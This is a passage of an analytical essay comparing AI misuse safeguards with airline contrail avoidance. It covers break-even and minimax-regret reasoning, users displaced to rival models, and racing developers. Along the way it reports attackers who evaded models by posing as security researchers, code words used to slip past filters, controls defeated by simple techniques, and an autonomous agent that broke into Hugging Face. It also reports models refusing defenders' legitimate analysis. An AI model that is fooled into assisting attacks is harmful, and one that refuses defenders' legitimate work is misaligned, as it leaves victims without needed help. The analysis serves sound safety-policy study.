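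| Checking success | Satellites show contrails, though not the warming from each one | Developers can count refusals, but not the disasters they prevented | Nobody can check a promised chance of preventing a disaster |
| What people can't undo | CO2 from the extra fuel | A successful attack, or the release of a model's weights | Acting early is worth more for AI |
| Concentration of harm | About 10 percent of North Atlantic flights cause 80 percent of the warming | Probably a few users, who can hide | Treating the worst cases first requires a way to find them |
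| Who pays | Airlines pay for the fuel, and everyone shares the warming | Developers pay for computing, users lose some answers, and the victims are mostly other people | Neither industry has enough reason to pay voluntarily, and AI users can also leave |

How easily a decision can be reversed depends on the kind of safeguard. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can remove a filter in a day, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. For a powerful new model, the value of keeping options open therefore favours starting with restrictions and loosening them later, whereas for contrails it slightly favours waiting.

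### Treating the worst cases first

A few flights, which Borella and colleagues call "big hits", cause most of the contrail warming. Airlines can start with these flights because forecasts let them identify many of them before take-off.

AI misuse is probably concentrated too, since few people want to build a weapon. But unlike humid air, a hacker can avoid detection by posing as a security researcher. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that attackers in recent break-ins deceived models by presenting the work as legitimate defence.

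The most dangerous users may also be the hardest to stop. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the effects of restricting a powerful AI model and separates capable attackers, such as states and organised criminals, from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get. Safeguards mainly deter opportunists, because capable attackers may be able to steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign rival's model.

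Suppose opportunists make 95 percent of misuse attempts but cause only 20 percent of the harm, and capable attackers account for the rest. A safeguard that stops 70 percent of the opportunists' attempts and 10 percent of the capable attackers' would stop 67 percent of all attempts but prevent only 22 percent of the harm. A developer that reported only the number of blocked attempts would greatly overstate the benefit.

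Developers can still start with the worst kinds of harm, as Anthropic did when it limited its first classifiers to biological weapons. They can be confident that helping with such a weapon is worse than helping with a prank, even if they can't tell who will ask.

### Judging the average

An airline can accept some harmful detours if detours across its fleet prevent warming overall. A developer can reason the same way about small, frequent harms, such as bad advice or help with petty fraud. Suppose 10 million conversations a year each have a 1 in 10 chance of causing $1,000 of harm, for an expected total of $1 billion. If the conversations are independent, the actual total will almost certainly be within 1 percent of that, so the developer would soon notice if its estimate was wrong.

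A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage also has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. But there is a 90 percent chance of no attack in a century. Even if the true chance were ten times higher, the developer would probably see no attack for 50 years. The developer can still use the average to compare expected losses, but can't rely on experience to correct the estimate. If the catastrophe were human extinction, no later successes could make up for it.

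As with detours, even frequent harms average out only if the mistakes are mostly independent. If someone publishes a way around an AI filter, any reader can use it until the developer fixes the filter.

### What a trial can measure

Sankar and colleagues needed only about 1,200 flights in each group to detect a drop in contrails. A developer could similarly assign users at random to a model with or without a filter, and compare refusals, complaints and common kinds of misuse between the two groups.

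Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations involves fraud, and a developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a filter that halves this rate. By the usual standard of statistical significance, the developer would need about 47,000 conversations with the filter and 47,000 without it, which a popular chatbot handles in well under a day. If the harm were instead an attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the developer would need about 47,000 years of observation with the filter and 47,000 without it.

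Trials can also show how much refusals bother people. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers. How the model responded affected their judgments far more than the user's intent did. A developer could use such results to make its safeguards less annoying, but it would need separate tests to find out whether partial answers help attackers.

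A developer can pay testers to attack its filter for the most dangerous requests and measure how often they get through, since no responsible developer would switch that filter off for half its users. The testers' success rate is a proxy for the real harm, as contrail length is a proxy for warming. But physics connects contrail length to warming, whereas the benefit of blocking an answer depends on what the attacker does next.

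### A safeguard that costs $20 million

In an invented example, a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year. Without it, the expected annual harm is somewhere between $1,000 and $1 billion, and experts disagree about where. If the safeguard removes half of the harm, the break-even harm is

$20 million / 0.5 = $40 million

The estimates fall on both sides of this figure, so the break-even test can't settle the decision.

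A rule that requires a 95 percent chance of benefit accepts the safeguard only if there is at least a 95 percent chance that the harm exceeds $40 million. Suppose every tenfold step in the range is equally likely, so that the harm is as likely to be between $1,000 and $10,000 as between $100 million and $1 billion. The chance that it exceeds $40 million is then only about 23 percent, so the rule rejects the safeguard. But the average harm is about $72 million, so the safeguard would prevent $36 million of harm on average and cost $20 million.

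A reasonably effective worldwide contrail avoidance programme passes the same rule, because even the low estimates of contrail warming are above the programme's break-even point. The rule works badly for the AI safeguard because most of the expected harm comes from a minority of cases.

Minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst mistake, gives the opposite answer. Let e be the fraction of the harm that the safeguard removes. In millions of dollars,

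largest regret from acting = about 20

largest regret from doing nothing = 1,000e − 20

Acting is the worse choice if the harm is only $1,000, because the developer wastes almost the whole $20 million, while doing nothing is worse if the harm is $1 billion. Under the rule, the developer adopts the safeguard if 1,000e − 20 is more than 20 (in millions of dollars), so e must exceed about 4 percent. If e is 50 percent, the largest regret is $20 million for acting and $480 million for doing nothing, so the safeguard is clearly the better choice under the rule.

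However, the 4 percent figure depends on the top of the range. The safeguard would have to remove over 40 percent of the harm if the harm could be no more than $100 million, but only 0.004 percent if it could be $1 trillion. A supporter of the safeguard could therefore win the argument just by imagining a larger disaster, which is harder to do with contrails.

### When users move to a rival

The example assumed that a blocked user gives up. If a rival offers a similar model without the safeguard, some will go there instead. Let d be the share of the prevented harm that reappears at the rival:

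fraction removed = 0.5 × (1 − d)

| Share that moves to the rival | Fraction of harm removed | Break-even harm | Largest regret from acting | Largest regret from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $40 million | $20 million | $480 million |
| 50% | 25% | $80 million | $20 million | $230 million |
| 80% | 10% | $200 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| 92% | 4% | $500 million | $20 million | $20 million |
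| 96% | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million | 0 |

With an average harm of $72 million, someone who compares expected losses would reject the safeguard once about 45 percent of the harm moved elsewhere. Someone who uses minimax regret would keep it until about 92 percent moved. Above 96 percent, the safeguard would cost more than it prevented even if the harm were $1 billion, so no rule would justify it.

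Contrail avoidance has no comparable problem. If one airline avoids making a contrail, another airline doesn't make it instead.

### How many people move?

The best measurements of this kind of displacement come from outside AI. Since 2023, 25 American states have required adult websites to check their visitors' ages, and Pornhub, the largest, has blocked access in most of those states. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) studied a changing panel of about 550,000 internet users. They found that for every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the laws and stayed open. Of the remaining hours, 30 continued through software that disguises a user's location, 10 moved to sites that had stayed open, and 10 disappeared.

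So about 80 percent of the restricted time continued in some form. An AI safeguard that blocked half of the harm and lost 80 percent of its effect in this way would remove only 10 percent of the harm. Adopting it would still be justified under minimax regret, but not under a comparison of expected losses. The analogy is rough because most of the people Brown and colleagues studied bypassed the block rather than switching sites. The AI equivalent is tricking the filter, which may be harder than disguising a location.

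Other evidence suggests people don't always switch. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, *Beyond Code* (2025) found no sign that many Italian software developers switched to GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The ban had similar effects on projects that Copilot covered and those it did not. But people now have many more models to choose from, and a programmer who loses an assistant for a few weeks may have less reason to look for another than a criminal whose plan depends on one.

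Some AI users find ways around safeguards. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes people in relationships with AI companions who used code words, such as "glow" for "love", to avoid triggering filters. One moved a companion from ChatGPT to a rival, Grok. Interviews like these can show that some people switch, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

Attackers may also carry on without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A count of refusals would record this as a success. The refusal might have made the campaign slower or less effective, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that.

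Safeguards can also drive away the people they should protect. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built with OpenAI technology broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AsiaOne reports that leading American models declined to analyse data from the attack because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. Such programmes can reduce this problem, but it would be better to add likely victims before an attack.

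### How soon is there a substitute?

Users can switch to a rival only once it has a good enough model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that the model was similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

Suppose displacement for the $20 million safeguard is zero for the first four months of a year and 95 percent after that. Over the whole year, the safeguard removes about 18 percent of the harm, and the break-even harm is about $109 million. But after the fourth month it removes only 2.5 percent of the harm, too little to justify the safeguard even under minimax regret. A safeguard can therefore stop being worthwhile even though the developer's model hasn't changed.

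The rival's own safeguards matter too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated those controls in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the results, so independent testers should repeat the comparison. If the results hold up, attackers who moved to GLM-5.3 would find its safeguards easy to bypass.

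A delay is still valuable if defenders use it. In Commey's model, if the developer sets no date for a public release, the chance that defenders are ready before capable attackers find a substitute is

μ / (μ + λ)

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish preparing and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. If attackers take four months on average and defenders also take four, the chance is 50 percent. If defenders take two months, it rises to 67 percent. Helping companies to repair their software faster can therefore increase the value of a restriction without making it any longer.

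Commey compared four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing the weights with few restrictions, and each was best under some assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases when the assumptions varied within narrow limits and in 32.3 percent when the limits were wide. These percentages depend on which cases Commey's model includes, so they aren't probabilities. The model is more useful for deciding what to measure, especially how long attackers and defenders would each need to find a substitute.

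### Competitive pressure

Displacement also gives each developer a reason to wait for the others. Suppose two developers each face an expected harm of $400 million from their own users, and each can buy a $20 million safeguard that would block half of it. If only one developer buys the safeguard, 95 percent of the blocked harm moves to the other developer, so the safeguard prevents only $10 million, which is less than its price. If both buy it, blocked users have nowhere to go, and each safeguard prevents the full $200 million, which makes both worth buying.

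This example assumes that the developers care about all the harm, including harm to other people. Even with no displacement, a developer that bears only 1 percent of the harm would recover the safeguard's cost only if the total harm were above $4 billion, four times the top of the range in the earlier example. Airlines also bear little of the harm from their contrails, but detours usually cost them little and don't stop passengers from getting what they paid for.

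*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes several models of this problem. In one from 2016, the value of finishing first weakens the incentive to be safe. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that could cause a shared disaster race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. The firms also find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their progress from each other.

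*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

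People often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, and not significantly less often than when it was 60 percent. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. But a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, other things being equal.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were ahead tended to choose more safely, but in the main analysis this effect was only just significant in one version and not in another. The researchers also hadn't planned these comparisons in advance. Each player risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer can impose risks on everyone else. The experiment is reasonable evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors, but it can't show how strongly AI companies influence one another.

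Competition doesn't always make products less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that leading developers coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. If the two developers in the example agreed to buy the safeguard, that would solve the problem, unless a third developer attracted the blocked users.

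### Safeguards that backfire

A badly planned detour can create a contrail, and a safeguard can likewise make an AI system less safe. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The safeguard uses a model to predict, before an agent acts, whether the action will cause harm.

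The researchers compared four agents with and without these predictions on simulated office tasks. Two of the four became less safe when they could ignore the warnings, but all four became safer, by about 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, when a warning could block an action. On simulated household tasks, however, blocking led three of the four to complete a smaller share of tasks with confirmed safety.

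Blocking also made the agents process about six times as much text on the office tasks. If a service spent $20 million a year on computing and its costs rose in proportion, the safeguard would add about $106 million a year. Even if the safeguard removed half the harm, that harm would have to exceed $200 million a year to justify the cost.

Other safeguards do better. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a set of learned rules for programming agents. Reviewers examined 300 runs and judged that the rules had prevented unsafe behaviour in 129 and introduced it in only 7. The rules also stopped the agent from completing some legitimate work in 55 runs, including 29 of the 129 they made safer. The average cost per run rose by 2.5 percent. The result is promising, but it counts incidents without weighing their severity, so one very harmful mistake could outweigh many small successes.

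Some safeguards backfire because they require something the model can't do. In *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instructions meant to make models check facts against their context made six out of seven models more likely to accept false claims. One model's error rate rose from 30.3 to 71.2 percent. Instructions for models to state their true role, which they can do without outside information, worked much better. The paper suggests that the fact-checking instructions gave the models a conflicting goal but no way to check the facts.

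A safeguard may also work in one setting and fail in another. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten AI agents and told some of them to behave ethically. As the share of agents with these instructions rose, an index of harmful group behaviour fell in English but rose in Japanese. When Fukui repeated the test on three families of models, the improvement in English held up, while the increase in Japanese depended on the model. The index combines several kinds of behaviour in simulated conversations, so it is weak evidence of harm to real people. But the result is a good reason to test safeguards in every language people will use them in.

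Suppose the safeguard in the $20 million example causes no displacement but could backfire, so that it will either remove half of the harm or increase it by 10 percent. Adopting it is still the minimax-regret choice, because the largest regret is $120 million from acting and $480 million from doing nothing. That choice would change only if backfire could increase the harm by more than 46 percent, and the probability of backfire would not affect it. By contrast, if we compare expected losses and the average harm is $72 million, adopting the safeguard is better only if the chance of backfire is below about 37 percent. Developers can learn something about that chance from ordinary tests, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.
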